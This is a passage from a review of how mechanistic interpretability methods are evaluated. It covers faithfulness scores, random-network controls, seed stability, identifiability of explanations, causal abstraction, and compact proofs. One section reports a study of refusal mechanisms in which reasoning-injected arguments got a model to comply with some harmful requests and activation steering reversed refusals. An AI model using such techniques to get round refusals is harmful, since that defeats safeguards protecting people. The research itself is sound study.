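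The choice of reference value is harder to settle, because it changes what the circuit has to do. Every prompt in the names task calls for a name. Replacing activations with their average over similar prompts preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Replacing them with zeros removes that information, so the circuit also has to determine that the next word should be a name. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task.

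Changing the reference can also change which circuit scores higher. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size and checked whether the one with the higher faithfulness score also agreed with the model's answers more often on new prompts. On a task that requires completing a range of years, the circuit that agreed less often scored higher in 4.4% of pairs when the researchers took replacement activations from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they used zeros.

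The experiment used to judge which circuit was "worse" relied on activations from other prompts, so part of the second figure reflects disagreement between two kinds of ablation. But when both tests used the same kind, the worse circuit still scored better in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of automatically found circuits, depending on which of four methods found them.

Interchange intervention accuracy tests a more detailed hypothesis. The researcher first writes down a simple procedure that the model supposedly follows, such as "find the city's state, then name the state's capital", and says which activations hold the state. The researcher then swaps those activations between many pairs of prompts:

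interchange intervention accuracy = swaps after which the model gives the answer that the procedure predicts / all swaps

If 90 of 100 swaps between Texan and Illinoisan cities produce the other state's capital, the accuracy is 0.9. This measure is stricter than checking whether performance falls, because the swap must produce a specific new answer.

A swap might still change facts that the researcher meant to leave alone. Karvonen and colleagues include a test called RAVEL, in which a researcher tries to make a model treat Paris as a city in Japan while the model still says that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how well the other facts stay intact.

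### Human interpretability

Explanation utility measures whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction with explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people predict a model's answers correctly 70% of the time with an explanation and 60% without one, the explanation's utility is 0.10. A misleading explanation can have negative utility. Barez and colleagues define debugging utility the same way, but with the probability that someone fixes an error. They also suggest measuring how far two people agree on what an explanation means, after allowing for agreement by chance.

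Trials with people are expensive, and their results depend on who takes part, because an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to a doctor. Researchers usually substitute an automated score such as detection scoring, in which a language model predicts from a feature's written description which new texts activate it:

automated score = correct predictions / all predictions

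Such a score can be high for descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word *stop*" has perfect recall because it covers every case in which the feature is active, but poor precision because it also covers many cases in which the feature is inactive. If the test's inactive texts are random, few of them will contain "stop", so the test will rarely reveal the mistake. An earlier automated score was high for such a description.

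A high automated score doesn't imply explanation utility, because someone might know exactly which texts activate a feature and still be unable to predict how the model will answer a question. A high score also doesn't imply stability across training seeds. One of Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, but the autoencoder trained with another seed had no closely matching feature.

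### What studies report and leave out

Few studies cover all five dimensions. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often pick favourable examples, omit simple baselines and say little about reproducibility. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists typical pitfalls for several kinds of method. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) notes that input attribution neglects the model's internal structure.

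| Method | What studies usually report | What they often leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | How much each part of the input mattered | Which internal steps carried the influence |
| Probes | How accurately the probe reads a concept | Whether the model uses the information |
| Sparse autoencoders | Reconstruction error, loss recovered, L0 | Agreement across seeds, and texts on which a feature should be active but isn't |
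| Circuits | How much performance the circuit preserves | Results with other corrupted prompts and reference values |
| Steering | How much the target behaviour changes | Side effects, and results on unfamiliar inputs |

To close these gaps, Barez and colleagues propose a protocol with five steps:

1. Choose the model, layers and behaviour, and write a set of tests with clear criteria for success.
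2. Choose baselines, such as random directions, single neurons or a probe trained on labelled examples.
3. Apply the method several times with different seeds and settings.
4. Measure all five dimensions.
5. Report all the results, including failures, unexplained behaviour and comparisons with the baselines.

The second step matters because a method can get a respectable score while learning very little. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, found that autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values performed competitively.

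Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas could be reasonable, and that thresholds such as the minimum effect for coverage may have little theoretical basis. Running all the measures could take too many resources for large studies, and the human trials are slow and subjective. A method's results may also depend on the task, so one that works well on factual recall could do badly on reasoning. They call the framework a starting point for standardisation. Its main benefit may be making omissions visible, since researchers who follow it can't report loss recovered without also reporting whether the features reappear under another seed.

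### Why the scores don't share a scale

Sparse autoencoders, circuits and steering vectors can all be used to change what a model says, but researchers measure them differently. They judge autoencoders by how well they reconstruct the model's activations, circuits by how much of the model's performance they preserve, and steering vectors by how they change its behaviour. A score of 0.85 could mean that an autoencoder undoes 85% of the increase in loss caused by mean ablation, that a circuit keeps 85% of the model's performance, or that a probe is right 85% of the time. These scores have different baselines. A probe that guesses on balanced yes-or-no questions scores 0.5, while an autoencoder that outputs only the mean activation scores 0 when mean ablation is the reference.

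Rescaling every score to run from 0 to 1 wouldn't make the scores comparable, because the endpoints differ between studies. They are usually the intact model and an ablated one, and the ablated model depends on the reference value, the layer and the components that the researcher replaces. The scores also measure different quantities. Variance in activations can't be converted into the probability of a right answer, because some activations vary a lot without affecting the answer and others vary little but do affect it.

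Scores within one family can be just as hard to compare. One circuit might consist of attention heads, another of neurons, and a third of features in a simplified stand-in for the model. Barez and colleagues write that researchers who use a stand-in must also show that it is faithful to the original, while those who use attention heads must explain what each head does. A circuit of features could score higher than a circuit of heads and still describe the original model less well.

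Researchers can compare methods directly by using them for the same task, such as steering a model towards the same behaviour, and measuring the same outcome. This would show which method steers better, but not whether the autoencoder explains the model more completely than the circuit does, because a method can steer a model well while explaining little of what it computes.

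## Can the methods tell learned structure from artefacts?

An interpretability method can score well on a network that has learned nothing. The standard warning comes from neuroscience, where researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the usual analysis. According to the analysis, activity in parts of the salmon's brain predicted the emotional content of the pictures.

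The analysis had tested many small regions separately without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 50 false alarms.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has a similar problem that is harder to fix. They gave BERT, an early language model, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% threshold. Correcting for the number of tests removes these correlations, but a probe can also do much better than chance on a random network, and the correction doesn't fix that. The paper cites similar results for saliency maps, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and the method behind interchange intervention accuracy.

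### Explanations as statistical estimates

Their proposal is to treat an explanation as an estimate, like the effect of a drug in a clinical trial. Researchers would state which questions about the model an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure error. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over the questions q of D(model's answer to q, e's answer to q)

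For a circuit, one question might be what the model would output if everything outside the circuit were ablated, and D might be the difference in the probability of "Austin". If even the best circuit has a large error, circuits of that kind don't fit the model. If several circuits have the same small error, researchers should report all of them. They should also report how much the result varies across seeds and datasets, and test the result against a stated alternative.

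One alternative is that a random network would have produced the same result. To test this, the researcher applies the method to B randomised copies of the network and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, none of which matches the real network, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on three kinds of probe, with 100 random copies each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly beat the random copies. The third probe predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of a small model called Pythia. The random copies kept the trained embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before the first layer. The embeddings alone accounted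 for about 45% of the variation in coordinates. This fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically significant by the end of the network.

A random network still gives "awful" and "wonderful" different activations, so a probe can learn which words appear in positive reviews. The test measures how much the trained network adds to that, so these results don't show that BERT fails to represent sentiment.

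Some researchers would rather improve the methods than add statistics. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies that people introduced one at a time. Other researchers judge methods by their usefulness, but Méloux and colleagues argue that a usefulness benchmark without a random comparison can also produce false positives. This is true, but a tool that beats strong simple methods on a practical task has already passed a similar check. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

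### Saliency maps that ignore the model

Researchers studying image classifiers used random controls years earlier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised a trained classifier's weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and checked whether its saliency maps changed. A map that stays the same can't help anyone debug the model, because it doesn't depend on what the model learned.

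Plain gradient maps, which show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and maps from a method called GradCAM changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network to memorise them. The network scored above 95% on those images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

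Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients combines the gradient with the image itself, so the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. But whether each pixel counted for or against the classification changed almost immediately, which someone looking only at the outline would have missed.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the weight test as a necessary condition that even the simplest explanation method should meet. The test isn't sufficient, because a method that drew a new meaningless pattern for every set of weights would also pass.

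### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders. They compared trained Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with several random versions of each. One version had all its parameters randomised, another kept only the trained embeddings, and a third was the model before training. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random embedding every time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

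They scored automatic descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap was wider in small models. An earlier study of one-layer transformers had found that such scores separated trained models from random ones.

One possible reason is that text is already sparse, because only a few of all possible words and topics occur in any passage. Suppose the activations entering a layer are x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zeros and D holds one direction for each entry. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

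Wx = (WD)z

An autoencoder may still be able to recover z, because only the directions have changed. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In toy experiments, random networks with such steps seemed to preserve sparse structure or even add to it, but Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results.

An autoencoder that finds a "Texas" feature in an untrained network may therefore have found something real, the presence of the word "Texas" in the text, but this doesn't show that the network had learned a concept. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the usual scores didn't reflect when they measured how many different words activate each feature. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained models, while in random models they mostly responded to one or a few.

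*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* instead randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. One version kept each feature's direction near its random starting point, another froze the directions, and a third froze the weights that determine when each feature activates. The rows below come from autoencoders of different types and sparsity, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

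| Score | Fully trained | Directions kept near random | Directions fixed at random | Activation weights fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing one fact without changing others (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |
| Identifying a concept from one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The near-ties in the second column are weaker evidence than they look, because the "near" condition still allows a lot of learning. A direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could still reach a cosine of up to √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, with any direction perpendicular to the start. Two random directions in a space this large have a cosine close to 0. When the directions were fixed, explained variance and the editing score both fell clearly, so these scores partly reflect what the autoencoder learned. The single-feature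 test hardly reflects learning, because with 73,728 features to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

### What a random control can show

Each control removes some structure and keeps the rest, so a method that beats one may still fail another.

| Control | What it keeps | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | How common each answer is | The information is readable from the activations |
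| Random layers with trained embeddings | Word meanings and the architecture | The trained layers add something |
| Fully random weights | The text and the architecture | The result depends on training |
| Shuffled labels | The network and its inputs | The link to the labels isn't chance |
| Random directions of equal size | The strength of the intervention | The effect is specific to the chosen direction |

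A finding that scores no better than a control may still be correct, because the result shows only that the score can't distinguish the finding from what the control keeps. Even when the finding scores better, the researcher may have described a real effect incorrectly.

### Changing the seed

A finding that depends on the model's training can also depend on chance, such as the random seed used to train an autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose extended their comparison of seeds from two autoencoders to nine, all trained on the same small model. About 35% of the features in any one autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell as more autoencoders were added, but so slowly that it seemed likely to level off above zero. Training the autoencoders for longer increased the overlap between seeds, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

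A shared seed can also make results look more stable than they are. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection. Another group had matched features between neighbouring layers using that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think the result probably depended on the shared seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction, offer a partial defence. In their study, automatic descriptions of unstable features mostly concerned the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively. From the description alone, GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

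They also tried to make the features more stable by pooling features from several runs, removing near-duplicates, and using the ones that reappeared most often to start a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, so stability had no obvious drawback. But pooling wouldn't remove features that an untrained network also produces.

These studies changed the autoencoder's seed and kept the language model the same. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that most circuit studies examine a single model. If researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they typically don't know whether it would exist in a copy trained from another seed.

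### Tests with a known answer

A stricter test is to apply a method to a system that people already understand. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* did this with artificial activations, each a sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 in a 100-dimensional space. It tested four types of autoencoder, all set to the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions (one found 3 out of 3,200). The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. High explained variance is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has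 found the right features, even when right features exist.

Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable across seeds than an older design. The artificial test didn't include the older design, so these results don't show which is better overall. They do suggest that measuring stability is a poor substitute for checking against a known answer.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from single transistors to the way it runs a program.

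"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed each of the 3,510 transistors in a simulated MOS 6502 chip in turn and checked whether each of three video games still started. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, removing any of another 1,565 had no effect, and removing any of the other 385 stopped only one or two games. Those 385 carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game happens to need at startup and another doesn't. It would therefore be wrong to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors", as a neuroscientist might.

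An analysis of the wiring was also misleading. It sorted transistors into several "types", some of which matched real roles, such as storing a value. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups came nowhere near explaining how it computes.

Neither a random control nor the specificity score would have caught the Donkey Kong error. Removing the transistor really does stop the game, and with the other two games as control behaviours, a transistor that stops only Donkey Kong scores a perfect 1. The mistake is in how the transistor is described, and the obvious way to expose it is to test more behaviours. Jonas and Kording say the experiment would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one sum. Interpretability researchers can do something similar with narrow prompts, though they can't be sure that a narrow prompt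 uses only one mechanism.

### Calibrating the instruments

Researchers can also check an instrument during an ordinary study. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six problems from a research programme on what leads models to refuse harmful requests. Each problem appeared in only one or two of the programme's four open models, so it's unclear how common the problems are elsewhere.

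One test checked whether a direction lies within the part of activation space that represents moral content. In the OLMo model, at the position that determines whether the model refuses, directions already known to be moral scored 0.40–0.47, but a score had to exceed 0.557 to stand out from random directions. Since the test missed these known moral directions, a low score at that position couldn't show that a direction was unrelated to morality.

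This happened because activations at this position vary along only about 15 effective dimensions. The moral subspace has three dimensions, and a random direction in a space of d dimensions typically overlaps with it by about √(3/d). That is 0.45 when d is 14.7, but about 0.03 when d is 4,000.

In Qwen, another of the models, the random comparison failed because one dimension held 59% of the variance. Random directions drawn to match the activations nearly all pointed the same way and scored up to 0.92, which almost nothing could have beaten. Rescaling each dimension before the test largely fixed this, although two reasonable repairs still gave conflicting results in one case.

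A third problem was that the calculation skipped a step in which OLMo rescales each component's output. The contributions of all the components to a direction should add up to the total, but without this step they added up to 3.05 times the total. An earlier check missed the error because it only required the ratio of the sum to the total to be at least 0.90. With the step included, the ratio was 0.9999.

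Two more errors came from measuring at the wrong point. In the first, it seemed that arguments could shift OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B only towards refusal. When Reblitz-Richardson started its reasoning with an argument for refusing, it refused 7 out of 7 harmless requests, but an argument for complying changed none of its 7 refusals of harmful requests. The model's tendency to refuse those was already at its maximum, so a weak argument had no visible effect. With stronger arguments, it complied with 6 out of 10. In the second, a difference of 1.03 between Llama and OLMo on a measure of this asymmetry fell to 0.26 at an earlier layer, because Llama's decision was already fixed by the original layer.

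The programme also failed one of its own random controls. It had found that pushing Llama's activations along a "harmfulness" direction reversed 23% of the model's replies. Reblitz-Richardson later compared this direction with 20 random ones of the same size, at two strengths. In this test the harmfulness direction reversed no replies, while the most disruptive random directions reversed 61% at one strength and 83% at the other. Many replies had been close to the borderline, so almost any large push could reverse them.

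## What decides between two explanations of the same behaviour?

An explanation can beat every random control while other explanations do just as well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. If y = (a + b)x, for example, measurements of x and y can show that a + b is 5, but not whether a is 2 or 3. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation passes a given test for a given behaviour.

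### Counting the explanations that fit

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search thoroughly. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways. For example, it could test that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could test separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and output 1 if either is true.

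Some researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then work out what its parts do. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in the XOR network on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 such readings each, making 45,543 explanations in all.

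Other researchers begin with an algorithm and look for a place in the network where it could be running. They test each candidate by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of activation swaps that change the output as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect-scoring ways to match them to neurons, including some for each algorithm.

These counts overstate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by one connection count separately, and so do two explanations that place the same algorithm in different neurons. But some of the conflict is real, since the same network also qualified as an implementation of two different algorithms.

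Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number found by the circuit-first search rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median found by the algorithm-first search rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations. In a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

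Whether the choice between two explanations matters depends on what they are for. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which make the same predictions but posit different underlying entities. Someone who only wants to control a model might accept any explanation that lets them do so. The choice matters more for predicting how the model will behave on untested inputs, because two algorithms can agree on every tested input and differ on others.

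Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the smallest explanation, the obvious tie-breaker, didn't single one out in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is the theory behind the swapping test. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm decides for each pair whether the objects match, then checks whether the two answers agree.

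Suppose the first pair of objects are the inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and the network has two neurons that compute

n₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

n₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Both neurons are 0 if the objects match; otherwise, one is 1 and the other is 0. A researcher can therefore map the two neurons onto the algorithm's variable "the first pair match", which is true when n₁ = n₂.

The researcher then tests the map by intervening. They copy n₁ and n₂ from a run in which the first pair match into a run in which they don't, and make the corresponding change in the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every such intervention,

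translation of the network's state after the intervention = the algorithm's state after the translated intervention

In the simplest version, each variable in the algorithm has its own set of neurons. Geiger and other colleagues had earlier trained a network on the matching task and found no such sets. They did find the algorithm after rotating the activations, or describing the same activations along different axes. Researchers now often use a computer to search for the best rotation.

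A rotation is a linear map, so this search assumes that the network represents each variable linearly. Some features seem to be represented nonlinearly, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map, so it seems natural to allow more flexible maps.

### A test that every network passes

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with no limit on the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof makes a few assumptions that they consider mild, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, that for any given output, every layer has some activations that would produce it, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables.

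The rough idea is that the activations in each layer still identify the input, so a complicated enough map can compute what the algorithm would answer after a swap and produce activations that make the network give that answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps for language models from the Pythia family, using the familiar task of choosing the right name in sentences where one of two friends gives something to the other. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models perfectly, although those models can't do the task. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% throughout training. A linear map came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained.

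With rotations, the variables in the matching task had seemed much harder to manipulate in a network's third layer than in its earlier ones, but this difference disappeared with flexible, non-linear maps. So a claim about where a network stores something may depend on the map the researcher chose.

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network represents in some other way, but allowing every map makes the test uninformative.

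The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so it is less damaging in practice than it sounds. One algorithm for the matching task, which begins by copying the first object, stayed near 50% with every kind of map Sutter and colleagues trained. The flexible map for the name task failed when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training sentences.

Geiger and colleagues build their reply on this last point. They accept the theorem and are even willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it. But they argue that not every true claim of this kind is explanatory. A good explanation should predict what happens in new cases. A child who uses the three-step algorithm to solve the matching task with shapes and faces, and who can tell up from down, should also be able to solve it with arrows. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables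 located with linear maps help predict how language models handle variations on a task, such as a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

This is a good answer to the random language models, because the flexible map failed this kind of test. It helps less with the XOR network, which has only four input combinations. Both algorithms give the right answer on all four, so no new cases remain where their answers could differ.

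Other researchers restrict the map instead. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that can't magnify the activations, though it notes that more than one map may still fit. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable. To find out where, a researcher also has to match each variable to a separate block of the network.

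### Three accounts of one kind of network

Rival explanations have also led to a real dispute about networks that learn to combine permutations. A permutation of five things is a way of rearranging them, like a shuffle of five cards. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 such permutations. Doing one shuffle after another has the same effect as some single shuffle. The networks have one hidden layer. They receive two permutations, a and b, and must output the combined permutation, ab.

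Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks in terms of matrices. Mathematicians can assign each permutation a matrix ρ so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining permutations, ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). In this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores every candidate answer c:

score(c) = trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)

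Here c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c = ab, because c⁻¹ then undoes ab completely.

The evidence for the theory looked strong. Two patterns it predicted explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's 120 outputs. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the neurons' activity that matched the main matrix product, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that the theory treats as noise did not hurt performance and often improved it.

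Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks using the same setup and task and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that the input a neuron receives from each permutation usually takes only a few distinct values. In their account, a neuron helps to determine, for example, whether the card in position 5 ends up in position 1.

Suppose the first shuffle moves that card to position k, and the second moves whatever is in position m to position 1. The card ends up in position 1 only if k = m. The neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on k, plus the negative of the number for m, so its total input is zero exactly when k = m. A nonzero total rules out every answer that puts the card in position 1. Together, neurons for all 25 combinations of starting and final positions can rule out every answer but the right one. Mathematicians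 call a set such as "all the permutations that move position 5 to position 1" a coset.

This account predicts that replacing each neuron's usual function with the absolute value would improve the network. The usual function outputs zero when a neuron's total is negative, so a single neuron misses some of the mismatches, and the network needs others with the signs reversed to detect them. When Stander and colleagues made the replacement, accuracy was perfect and the loss fell. The matrix account does not predict this improvement.

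They also found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They showed that a network which counts shared cosets would produce outputs that correlate with the traces in the matrix account, so some of the best evidence for the matrix account also fitted the coset account.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that each side had found a real property of these networks. The matrices that matter most in the networks rearrange a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, just as the permutations rearrange five cards. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's response to one permutation has this structure exactly when it has both of the properties that the earlier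 papers described.

Both papers had left out how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues didn't explain how the hidden layer multiplies the matrices, and Stander and colleagues didn't explain why the numbers cancel only when they should or what the network's bias terms do. The new account also explained why networks learn one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size, a puzzle from the first paper. The more common type needs a set of only 5 vectors, and so 5² = 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

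Lan and colleagues say that the first two accounts could not be compared because of their experimental methods. But the setups were the same, so the larger problem seems to be that neither paper could measure how much its explanation left open. Interventions didn't provide this measure. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account couldn't be right, they got results in the same direction as before.

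### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues used a measure that does penalise gaps. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) had proposed turning an explanation into a proof that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. A better explanation raises the guaranteed figure and makes the proof less work to check. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave higher guarantees.

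Two extreme cases show why both criteria matter. A program that always reports that accuracy is "at least 0%" is fast and never wrong, but useless. A program that runs the network on every input finds the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how the network works. For permutations of five things, it checks 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs. For each pair it computes scores for 120 candidate answers, and each score sums contributions from all m neurons in the hidden layer.

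Wu and colleagues' proof takes a shorter route:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer to any other.
3. For each pair of inputs, calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than that limit.

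Suppose, for example, that the idealised network scores the right answer 10 points above any other, and its differences from the real network can reduce that margin by at most 4. The real network must then also give the right answer. The explanation saves work in the second step because it implies that the idealised network treats all pairs alike, so one run gives the margin for all 14,400. The third step still has to cover every pair, but it doesn't have to calculate every candidate's score separately.

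| | Running every input | Proof from Wu and colleagues' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| How the cost grows | m × 120³ = 1,728,000m | m × 120² = 14,400m |
| Average time | 2.20 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Average guaranteed accuracy | 100% | 50.4% |

The formulas suggest a 120-fold reduction in work, but they omit constant factors, and the actual reduction was about threefold. The actual reduction would be greater for larger groups of permutations.

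The guarantees for the 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained averaged 50.4%, but 45% of the networks got at least 95% and about half got 0%. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many didn't fit the explanation. Some, for example, lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier papers described, so checking for those properties alone wouldn't have revealed the problem.

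A proof based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network. That doesn't make the account false, and Wu and colleagues agree that it contains real observations. Turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and a poorly constructed proof can give a low guarantee even when the explanation is good. Wu and colleagues therefore see proofs and interventions as complementary. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one is only weak evidence against it. A failed intervention can refute an explanation, but a successful one supports it only weakly.

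Compact proofs give researchers a reason to prefer one explanation to another that doesn't depend on which one sounds better. They don't make explanations identifiable, though, since two different explanations could give equally good guarantees with equally short proofs.

### Description length

Another way to compare explanations is by how much they compress. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, because anyone who has found the regularities in some data can describe it more briefly. The principle of minimum description length turns this into a score, and the explanation with the lowest total wins:

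description length = bits needed to state the explanation + bits needed to correct its errors

The table of right answers for the permutation task has 14,400 entries. Naming one of 120 permutations takes log₂120, or about 6.9 bits, so the whole table takes about 99,500 bits. Suppose one explanation takes 500 bits to state but gets 144 entries wrong. Each correction takes 13.8 bits to identify the wrong entry and 6.9 to give the right answer, which brings the total to about 3,500 bits. An explanation that takes 1,000 bits and makes no errors would be better, although it takes twice as many bits to state.

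This version of the score couldn't have settled the dispute over permutations, because the matrix and coset accounts both produce the correct table. To choose between them, researchers would have to describe the network's activations as well as its answers.

Description length could help with the dilemma about maps. If the bits needed to specify the map count towards the total, a very flexible map lowers the total only if it removes enough errors to offset the bits it adds. Researchers who worked on probes faced the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and some proposed description length as the answer. But according to Sutter and colleagues, that debate was never resolved.

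One difficulty is that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. The coset account is shorter in a language that has a word for "coset", and the matrix account is shorter in one that has a word for "trace". This may not matter much for long descriptions, but it could easily decide between two short ones. Compression also isn't the same as understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original file but usually no easier to understand.

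### Beyond small networks

The networks in both studies of compact proofs are tiny. Gross and colleagues identify "compounding structureless errors" as the main obstacle to extending the method to larger ones. An explanation never matches a network exactly, and the part it misses may have no pattern that a proof could use. The proof must then allow for the largest error that part could cause. If each layer could double an error, the worst-case error would grow from 0.1 to about 102 after ten layers, even if the errors in the real network mostly cancel out. A guarantee that allows for an error of that size is probably useless.

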